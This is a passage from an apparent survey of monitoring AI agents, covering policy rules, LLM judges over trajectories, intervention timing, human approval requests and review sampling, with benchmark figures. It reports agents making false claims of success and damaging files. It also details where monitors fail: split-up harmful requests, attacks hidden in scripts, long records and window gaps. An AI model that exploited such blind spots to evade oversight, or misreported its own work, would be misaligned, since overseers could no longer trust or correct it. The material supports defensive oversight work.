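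These results are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards they then tested. The *Tether* policy was revised several times using benchmark runs, and its results cover only runs in which the monitor could model every action. Tiffany and colleagues set a harder test. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and they counted an attack as successful if the rules permitted any sequence of actions that achieved its goal.

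The robot lost about 7% of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. In a separate test on risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers inspected them and found 58 harmless. All 58 came from four of the 25 risk categories, so a few poor rules can cause most of the false alarms.

Many of the blocks in the *Tether* tests were arguably correct. Of the 74 harmless runs it blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven involved contact with outside sites that the task hadn't declared. The other 17 were clear false alarms, in which a search command opened secret files whose contents the agent didn't need. But blocking even 4.7% of harmless runs is a burden when real violations are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor would block about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one.

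On the same runs, Anthropic's auto mode classifier caught 91.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Given the *Tether* policy in writing, the classifier blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than *Tether* did, but caught slightly fewer harmful ones, 89.2%. It sometimes allowed requests to sites that weren't on the policy's list and could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

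A block does less harm when the agent has another way to finish the task. On the long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues' rules blocked about two actions per task, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. Blocks were much rarer on the short tasks, but 11 of the 20 runs with a block failed. These blocks mostly stopped the action the user had asked for, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

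A more detailed rule can block less of an agent's legitimate work than a crude one. Tiffany and colleagues compared their rules with lists of permitted tools. A language model wrote both afresh for each task. In one task, the model left email off the list because of the risk of a leak, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the task required. The more detailed rules allowed the email, but only to the person who had asked for it. On the long tasks, they ruled out twice as many attacks as the lists did, and the agent completed more tasks.

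Blocking an action can even help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tasks in which a forbidden action would have silently corrupted a database, leaving the agent unable to finish correctly. Small programs that checked each action against the database before it ran raised the success rate.

The long tasks took 679 seconds on average with Tiffany and colleagues' rules and 548 without. Almost all of that delay comes from writing the rules, since checking a rule takes a few milliseconds at most unless it needs an AI judge. A company that writes its rules once and reuses them would avoid most of the delay.

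### What these rules cannot express

Over 80% of the attacks that Tiffany and colleagues' rules failed to exclude depended on the meaning of a text. In one of their tests, the attacker wanted a summary of interview feedback to present a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". A rule can require the agent to read the feedback first and to write only to the summary file, but a false summary meets both requirements. The rule can also require an AI judge to answer a narrow question, such as whether the summary matches the feedback. The guarantee then depends on the judge, though the other restrictions still hold if the judge is wrong. *Tether* has the same limit. Between 22% and 28% of the runs in its two benchmarks required a judgement about content, such as whether new code in a file the agent was allowed to edit was malicious.

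A rule can't be more precise than the request behind it. If a user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, a rule based on that request permits a reply to either.

Broad tools cause a similar problem. A rule can easily limit the recipient and amount of a payment, but if a tool runs any program the agent writes, the program's text may not reveal what it will do. *Tether* observes the program's effects instead, while Tiffany and colleagues removed the general tool for running Python code from their long tasks.

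A monitor that checks one unfinished run cannot enforce rules about what must eventually happen or rules that compare runs, however expressive its rule language is.

Rules on tool calls also don't cover the agent's final answer. One attack on the short tasks only tried to make the agent output a particular sentence, and it accounted for 36% of the successful attacks. A company could have the agent deliver its answers through a tool, but the check on that tool would have to judge what the answer means.

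## Using AI models to judge whole trajectories

Suppose a customer-service agent may promise customers only what the company's records support. A program can check that the agent looked up the order before it issued a refund, but it can't tell whether a sentence in the agent's reply amounts to a promise, or whether anything the agent read supports it. A person could, but nobody has time to read every trajectory, so some companies use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the written rule and some or all of the trajectory, and returns a verdict, often with a reason and the number of the offending step.

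### Four ways to read a run

The simplest judge reads the finished record once. It has all the evidence, including what happened after each action, and the company pays for only one reading. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which measures the progress of agents that operate a computer, settled on this design after much experimenting, even for runs of hundreds of steps. But the verdict comes too late to prevent anything, and the judge can miss an important detail in a long record.

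A sequential monitor reads everything so far after each step, or before each proposed action, and decides whether the agent may continue. It can therefore stop a harmful run, but it often has to decide before the decisive evidence exists. It also has to read much more. If a run has 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), one reading at the end covers 50,000 tokens. Rereading the whole record after every step covers 1,275,000, about 25 times as many, though storing the model's work on earlier steps can reduce the computation. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind for agents that do scientific research. It reads each proposed tool call together with all the earlier ones, and a separate safety review at each stage of the research takes account of warnings from earlier stages. The monitor and the reviews together made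 runs 37–44% slower.

A company can also cut the record into windows of, say, 20 steps and have the judge score each one separately. Each input is then short, and several copies of the judge can run at once. But each score is based on only one window. If the agent reads confidential prices at step 4 and emails a summary at step 45, no window contains both steps. Overlapping windows would help only if the two steps were less than 20 apart.

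A judge can connect distant steps by reading summaries instead of the full record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic used summaries to monitor customers whose agents operate computers. A language model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the overall pattern, citing interactions that a person can check. The other requests can show whether a request to click a button on a website is part of a software test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

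Anthropic staff rated 96% of the summaries of single interactions as accurate enough for judging harm, and 98% as complete enough. But one report may rest on hundreds of summaries. If 2% leave out something important, and the omissions are independent, a set of 100 summaries has an 87% chance of including at least one with such an omission. A detail can also seem minor in one interaction and matter only in combination with another. The summarising instructions in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) partly address these problems by requiring the model to attach a source to every fact and to return a request for the original text when the exact wording matters or the evidence is insufficient.

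### The same runs with more or less of the record

The most direct way to measure what a checker gains from seeing the whole trajectory is to give it the same runs with different parts of the record. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did this with a program rather than a language model. Their monitor compares an agent's next action with the user's restrictions, such as a rule that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. In 80 test cases, the next action broke a restriction only because of what had happened earlier. The monitor detected 69 of these violations with its record of earlier steps and 16 without it. The record made little difference to false alarms, which occurred in 5 of 120 harmless cases with it and 3 without it.

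*VIGIL* (2026) compared tools that check one action at a time with a language model that read the whole record, using the same runs and policies. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of violations a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Two rule-based tools, AgentSpec and Progent, scored 57.6% and 50.3%, and the language model scored 76.8%. The model still missed 24 violations of rules about the order of events, although a program with the right memory could check those rules exactly. The tools and the model also differ in method, so the model's higher score may not come only from reading the whole record. The results also depend on the choice of test cases. *VIGIL* notes that in some other benchmarks a single action usually reveals the violation, which suits tools that check single actions.

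Swaminathan and colleagues looked for runs in which a step-level monitor had approved every tool call but the language model GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. They found 80, and their check with history detected 63 of them. In one run, three requests to biological databases and tools were each routine but together pointed towards dangerous research. The researchers chose only runs that the step-level monitor had missed, so the result doesn't show whether that monitor catches other violations that the check with history misses.

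In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared a judge that reads the whole run with one that reads only the request and the agent's final reply. The test used a simulated support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one inserted fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. The language model Qwen2.5-14B, reading only the request and reply, flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. Where the reply was unchanged, it flagged each faulty run exactly as often as the correct run it came from, and it could do no better because it read the same text for both. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of the correct runs. If a vendor reports only the share of bad runs its judge catches, that share may be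 high partly because the judge flags many runs, good and bad.

The judge's instructions also affect which faults it catches. When Qwen2.5-14B received every step but had to judge only the reply, it missed some of the faults it had caught before. When it had to check the steps, it mostly overlooked problems in the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to each of 50 replies. The judge flagged one of these promises every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out more generally that most judges and benchmarks check whether the agent did something forbidden. An agent that never files a required receipt can pass such a test, so a company should also ask the judge to check whether the agent fulfilled its duties.

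A harmful task can also reach an agent as a series of requests that each look harmless. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen, Joshi and colleagues, studied this with 50 tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 50% to 10% when the model received the tasks in parts instead of whole. Language models acting as monitors could tell malicious series from harmless ones with up to 86% accuracy, but they did clearly better when they could see the original instruction. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the series also contained unrelated harmless requests. More capable models weren't necessarily better monitors, and neither basic prompting techniques nor combining several monitors reliably helped. The 86% figure also counts missed attacks and false alarms together, but a company needs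 to know each rate separately.

### Runs that go wrong without an attacker

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects runs in which the agent goes wrong by itself, whereas in many safety tests somebody is trying to make it misbehave. In one run, the agent looks up a hotel's address, gets an error message and gives the user an address anyway.

HINTBench contains 596 trajectories with an average of 24 steps. Language models generated 536 of them, of which 136 are safe and 400 contain one to three inserted faults. The other 60, half of them safe, are reconstructions based on audits of real office agents. Labels mark 978 risky steps and the type of fault in each. The five types, which divide into twelve subtypes, are exceeding what the user authorised, relying on something the system couldn't do, making an unsupported claim, skipping a required procedure and losing track of what had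 already happened.

The table gives F1 scores on the 536 generated runs. For the three columns about steps, an answer counts as correct if it is within three steps of the labelled step.

| Judge | Is the run risky? | Which steps? | Which steps, and which of 5 types? | Which steps, and which of 12 subtypes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
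| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |

The models are much further behind people at finding the risky steps than at recognising a risky run, even though the allowed range of seven steps covers more than a quarter of an average run. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored lower at detecting risky runs on its high reasoning setting than on its low one (68.8 against 73.0), but about two points higher at finding the steps.

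A model with a detection score of 80 can also raise many false alarms. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 350 of the 400 risky runs, but also 33 of the 136 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower, at 76.1, and flagged 303 risky runs and 16 safe ones. A company that can't investigate many alarms might prefer Opus.

Specialised guard models, tested with their standard prompts, did much worse. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged only 5 of the 400 risky runs. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B flagged 383 of them, but also 126 of the 136 safe ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 75% that a program would score by flagging every run.

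To imitate a sequential monitor, Wang, Hou and colleagues cut off each risky run immediately after its first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.5% of the complete risky runs but only 40% of the shortened ones. It also flagged safe runs less often when they were unfinished, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. The complete runs probably offer more evidence, since they include any later faults and the consequences of the first one. A judge that does well on finished runs may do badly while someone can still stop the agent.

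### How many alarms are false

A judge that checks every step of a long run will often flag good runs by mistake, even if its false alarm rate per step is low. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps and its errors are independent. It passes all 50 steps of a good run with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so it flags about 39% of good 50-step runs at least once. For good 400-step runs, the figure is about 98%. To flag only 1% of good 50-step runs, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per step, or one in 5,000.

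The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a sequential monitor rereads mostly the same text each time. If all the false alarms came from the same 1% of runs, perhaps because those runs involve a file with an alarming name, the judge would flag only 1% of good runs. Without assuming independence, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. A company should therefore measure false alarms per run instead of estimating them from a rate per step.

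False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones when violations are rare, as in the *Tether* example. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and a judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In 100,000 runs, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Catching every bad run would raise this only to about 5%. If the judge still caught 90% of bad runs, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct. With the rates that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had on the complete HINTBench runs, only about one alarm in 280 would be correct.

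A company needs a lot of evidence to show that a false alarm rate is that low. Mohammadi's judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but a judge with a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6% could do the same by chance. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, nearly half of the alarms would be wrong if 5% of runs were faulty. If 1 run in 1,000 were faulty, about 98% would be wrong. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would have to test about 3,000 correct runs without a false alarm.

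Very low alarm rates are possible in practice. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. That is less than one in 10,000, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. The number of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but it may have missed problems that employees didn't notice either.

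A company can also have a second judge review the alarms, much as Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code does with its slower second stage. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent of the first judge's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be correct.

### Errors that judges and agents share

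If the second judge makes the same errors as the first, it will confirm the false alarms too. Mohammadi tested something similar by taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model, with some random variation. The model caught 86% of the faults with one verdict. If the errors had been independent, a majority would have caught about 94%. The majority caught 84%, because the model tended to miss the same faults each time.

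The judge can also make the same errors as the agent, such as misreading the same text, even when it reads the whole trajectory. In the insurance example, the detector's model might dismiss the same floor-area discrepancy as the workflow's model. Swaminathan and colleagues nevertheless used the same model for judge and agent, which they say avoids a mismatch between the two.

A judge from another developer may make different errors, but models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. A company can test this by having both models judge faulty runs that people have labelled. If each model misses 10% of the faults and both miss the same 1%, their errors look independent. If both miss the same 9%, the other developer's model adds very little.

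A program can also catch some of the faults that a judge misses. In Mohammadi's test, eight programmed rules caught every fault of four types, with no false alarms, but none of the faults of the other two types. One of the types they missed was the invented promise, which can't be detected without reading the reply. It makes sense to have a program check amounts, permissions and the order of steps, and to ask the judge only about what the program can't check.

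### Long records

Most test runs are short compared with the thousands of steps an agent can take. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 whole trajectories, half of them unsafe, averages nine turns per run. Even so, according to *DriftNet* (2026), benchmarks of this kind report that leading models reach only 76.7% F1 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

Judges usually do worse as records get longer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had judges choose the better of two runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The judges also often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a long run when many successful, harmless steps came before it. This is worrying because a composition failure may become visible only at the last step.

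Performance declines much more in some monitors than in others as sessions get longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on a task of comparing two records, in sessions that ranged from 2 turns to 64. Two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict this drop. Average performance across the seven fell smoothly as sessions got longer, but no individual monitor followed that pattern.

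Longer runs seem to make it especially hard for judges to find the step where a run first went wrong. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges lost more accuracy at locating the first error than at rating individual steps. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a task to fail, identified the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Both results concern mistakes in ordinary tasks, not safety violations. Length may not be the only cause. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relation between length and accuracy in automatically generated failures. In hand-made failures, very long records were much harder because the error was surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text.

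The safest course is to test a judge on runs as long as the company's own. Testers can take a long run that went well, insert a known fault near the beginning, middle or end, and compare the judge's verdicts on the altered and original versions.

### When people disagree about the verdict

All these scores depend on somebody knowing the right answer. For HINTBench, three people independently decided whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate runs, and all three agreed on 71% of them. The researchers used only runs that all three had accepted. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases the reviewers disagreed on, which a real company would still have to judge.

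Benchmarks also differ in what they count as unsafe. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on a web page, and the agent reads it and ignores it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) labels such a run safe because the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted. *DriftNet* puts resisted attacks in their own category, so the label still shows that there was an attack. A company that wants to hear about every attempted attack should use a separate category too.

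People may also disagree about the step at which a run went wrong. In the purchasing example, the third $90 order breaks the daily limit, but someone could say the mistake was the agent's earlier decision to buy three items. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard. Where a dataset had no reliable step labels, GPT-5.1 suggested a step and two people reviewed it independently. The researchers excluded runs without a clear answer from their timing measurements. *StepSafe* (2026) instead marks three points in an unsafe run: the first sign of trouble, the first unsafe action and the harm itself.

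When a language model supplies the labels, a judge can score well by making the same mistakes as that model. GPT-4o labeled which runs in the *SciTrace* test were unsafe. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its safety scores correlated with people's scores at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science.

Before testing a judge, a company can have two people label the same 100 runs. If they disagree about 15 of them, a judge that disagrees with either person on 15 runs may do as well as a second person would. In that case, a clearer rule would probably improve oversight more than a better model.

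## When to stop an agent, and what a human reviewer needs to see

A monitor that reads only finished runs can't prevent harm, but one that steps in early will also stop many runs that would have ended well. How long a monitor should wait depends on when the harm becomes foreseeable and when it becomes unavoidable.

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. In one run, the agent mistakenly sends the invoice rows too.

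| Step | What the agent does | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the invoices | No sign of it |
| 2 | Copies the invoice rows into report.csv | Foreseeable for the first time |
| 3 | Adds the totals below the rows | Foreseeable |
| 4 | Attaches report.csv to an email to the auditor | Likely |
| 5 | Sends the email | Avoidable until this step runs, complete afterwards |

An agent doing the job properly might take the same first three steps, then delete the rows before attaching the file. A monitor that stops every agent at step 2 prevents the leak but also stops the agent that would have deleted them. A monitor that checks each action before it runs can wait until step 5 and check whether the rows are still in the file. One that reads the log after each action has to intervene after step 4.

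Suppose the leak would cost $10,000 and stopping a good run wastes $100 of work. If the monitor had only one chance to step in, it should stop the agent whenever the probability of a leak is above about 1%. Copying the rows into a file might well be that risky. But if the monitor can still stop the agent at step 5, waiting adds almost no risk and lets the good runs finish. Waiting is more dangerous if the monitor may not recognise the last step, for example because a script sends the email. It is also a poor choice when the harm grows with every step, as it does with purchases the company can't return.

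### A monitor trained to wait

*StepSafe* trains a monitor to make this choice, using unsafe runs with three steps marked: the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening prevents the harm. In the invoice example, the first is step 2 and the other two are both step 5. The last two can also be different steps. For instance, an agent might break the policy by putting a confidential file in a public folder, but intervening could still prevent the harm until it sends someone the link.

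The language model GPT-5.6 Luna placed the marks after reading each complete run. A second model, which received only the record up to the marked step, accepted, revised or rejected each mark. This is a useful safeguard because knowing how a run ends can make an early step look more suspicious than it was. The researchers also generated 512 unsafe runs and paired each with a safe run that is identical up to the violation and then differs in one respect, such as the recipient or a permission. A rule that stopped the unsafe run before the violation would also stop the safe one.

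At each step, the monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Before the first sign of risk, continuing scores +1, and asking or stopping scores −1. Between the first sign and the violation, asking scores +1, stopping scores +0.5 and continuing scores −1. At the last step where the violation can still be prevented, stopping scores +1, and asking or continuing scores −1.

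The training compares each of the monitor's answers only with other answers to the same step of the same run. A correct decision to continue at step 1 is therefore not penalized if the monitor misses a violation at step 5. Few steps call for intervention, so the training gives those steps together as much weight as all the routine ones. When the monitor repeatedly raises the same kind of false alarm, it writes a rule describing when that alarm is mistaken. The training uses the rule only if it would dismiss at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar real violations.

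The researchers tested two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs it failed to stop in time | Safe runs it interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
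| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

StepSafe-4B missed fewer unsafe runs and interrupted fewer safe ones than StepGuard, the strongest earlier open-source monitor. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent missed few unsafe runs, but they interrupted more than half of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, missed about as many unsafe runs as StepSafe-8B and interrupted fewer than half as many safe ones. StepSafe's main advantage is probably that a small model is cheap to run before every action.

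In unsafe runs, StepSafe-4B first intervened at the last step at which harm could still be prevented 30% of the time, and one step earlier 29% of the time. It intervened at least two steps early in 20% of the runs, and too late or never in 21%. A detection rate alone doesn't show this timing. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, for example, flagged 44% of unsafe runs but only 24% in time.

The researchers also paired 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. StepSafe-4B judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs. The model it was built from did so in only 36.4%, because it flagged both runs in most pairs. But StepSafe-4B still interrupts one safe run in five, so nearly all of its interruptions would be unnecessary in ordinary work, where unsafe runs are rare.

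### Replacing one action

A supervisor can also correct an agent instead of stopping it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issued refunds, recalled products and corrected stock records. Some of the shop's rules, such as an annual cap on a customer's compensation, apply across steps.

A supervising model followed a recorded run without knowing whether it would fail. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action go ahead or substitute another, but it could make only one substitution per run. The researchers then restored the simulation to the point of the substitution and had the agent continue five times from the substitute action and five times from the original. If the agent succeeded four times out of five with the substitute and once with the original, the supervisor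 gained 60 points. This comparison keeps the supervisor from getting credit when the agent would have recovered anyway.

The table shows the average gains on 62 failed runs and the effect on 25 successful ones. In a separate test, models diagnosed the same failed runs afterwards, and the researchers scored the models' corrections the same way.

| Supervisor | Gain on failed runs, live | Gain on failed runs, diagnosed afterwards | Good runs interrupted | Effect on good runs |
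|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | – | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

The two best live supervisors rescued a little under half of the failing runs on average. None of the five lowered the average success rate of the good runs, because the agent usually completed the task despite the substitution. This result probably understates the danger to good runs, because Canale and Soulis used only those that succeeded at least 80% of the time when replayed, which excludes the runs that a clumsy correction would be most likely to break.

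All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in whether their new action helped. GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse when supervising live than when reviewing a run afterwards, when it knew the run had failed and could change any step. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order. The agent still had to make the decisive choice later and could repeat its mistake. For the other three models that took both tests, the difference was too small to be clear. Still, a company that picks a live supervisor for its skill at explaining past failures may pick the wrong one.

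A correction can also come too late. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of each failed run, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. A change at the last step can prevent a leak by blocking an email, but it doesn't correct a refund that the agent issued twenty steps earlier.

A supervisor also can't count on the agent to report trouble. *CURA* (2026) found that 61 of 64 false claims of success by agents that operate computers mentioned no obstacle. An outside monitor that watched the agents' behaviour and called in a stronger model on 38 runs recovered 23 of 70 failures.

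### People faced with many requests

Many companies leave the final decision to a person, who may have little time and information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed all actions without prompts, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

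Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which a classifier made the approval decisions. Users could choose their mode, so differences between users may explain part of this gap.

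Setting rules in advance may not help either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Another decided only on actions that a model referred to them and blocked 54%. A third group, which first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, blocked 40%.

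The third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Yan's standard for "excessive" is strict, since one of these actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved. Some of the third group also joined after random assignment ended. Still, the result suggests that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each.

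Long records are hard to review even for people who take their time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the first study, ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. One participant, ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

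The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't clearly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. These studies were small, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a larger one with a similar result. In it, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran only generic checks.

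### What an approval request has to show

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better requests lead to better decisions. They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
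| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the information at all. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the last format than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from people being more cautious in general.

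The last format has the user's restriction, word for word, at the top. Below it are the exact action, taken from a trusted record rather than the agent's description, and one statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps. For the invoices, the statement is that the attachment contains raw rows and the email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events that support the statement and see whether any evidence is marked as missing.

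The same approach works for totals. A request to buy toner for $90 gives the reviewer no reason to refuse unless it also lists the day's two earlier purchases and shows that this one would bring the total from $180 to $270, above the $250 limit. For the insurance account, the reviewer would need all four original exceptions, including the three that earlier steps removed, with the reasons. The reviewer would also need a link to the full submission, because the decisive fact may be missing from a summary. If the agent changes the action after the reviewer approves it, the program should ask for approval again.

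Reviewers can still approve an unsafe request when it is presented well. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the organised format, the same number as with the log. A wrong statement from the monitor could also mislead them, though the study didn't test this. In real work, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, so reviewers may stop reading carefully.

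It therefore makes sense to ask people only when a program can't decide. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions by itself, the number of malicious runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. The researchers suggest sending people the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence, with an explanation of what is missing.

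### Sampling finished runs

Nobody can read every finished run, but a company can review a sample. If one run in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including one that does. For a 95% chance, the company would need to review about 3,000 runs.

So the company should also select runs in which a breach is more likely, such as those with totals close to a limit, values that changed after a gate ran, or alarms that someone overrode. It should keep the two samples separate, because only the random one can be used to estimate the overall breach rate.

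The reviewer should start from the original documents, since an agent's report may omit an important choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find such choices and point to evidence that a person can check. A company can measure how much its reviewers miss by adding known violations to their queue. Anthropic did this by replacing the text of one prompt per session.

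A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

### Undoing an action

Late detection matters less when the company can undo the damage. It can return the third $90 purchase or restore a file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that the auditor has read. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the same distinction in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the system controls access to tools, but only six made clear where someone could step in, and two how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

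A company can make more actions reversible by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, choosing suppliers that accept cancellations, and marking records as deleted instead of erasing them. These measures also make monitoring easier, because the last chance to prevent a bad result comes later. With a ten-minute delay, a judge could read the whole invoice run before the email left the company.

Cleaning up after an agent may require judgement too. If the agent has sent spam, for example, someone has to decide whether to write to the recipients again. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had 30 people with programming skills rate how agents dealt with harm the agents had already caused.

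### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but normally not an agent that buys office supplies. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its outputs.

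These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, from 2 December 2027. For systems built into products or used as their safety components, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

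Article 14 doesn't specify what an approval request must contain. But a person who sees only the next action will struggle to notice an anomaly in the total, and a person who sees a score without the evidence behind it will struggle to interpret it. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do without considering whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. An overseer with eight seconds per request almost certainly can't do what the rules require.

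## Harms spread over several agents, sessions or accounts

An overseer with a complete record of one run can still miss a breach if part of it happened in another agent's run, an earlier session, or a second account belonging to the same customer.

### An advisory agent and a trading agent

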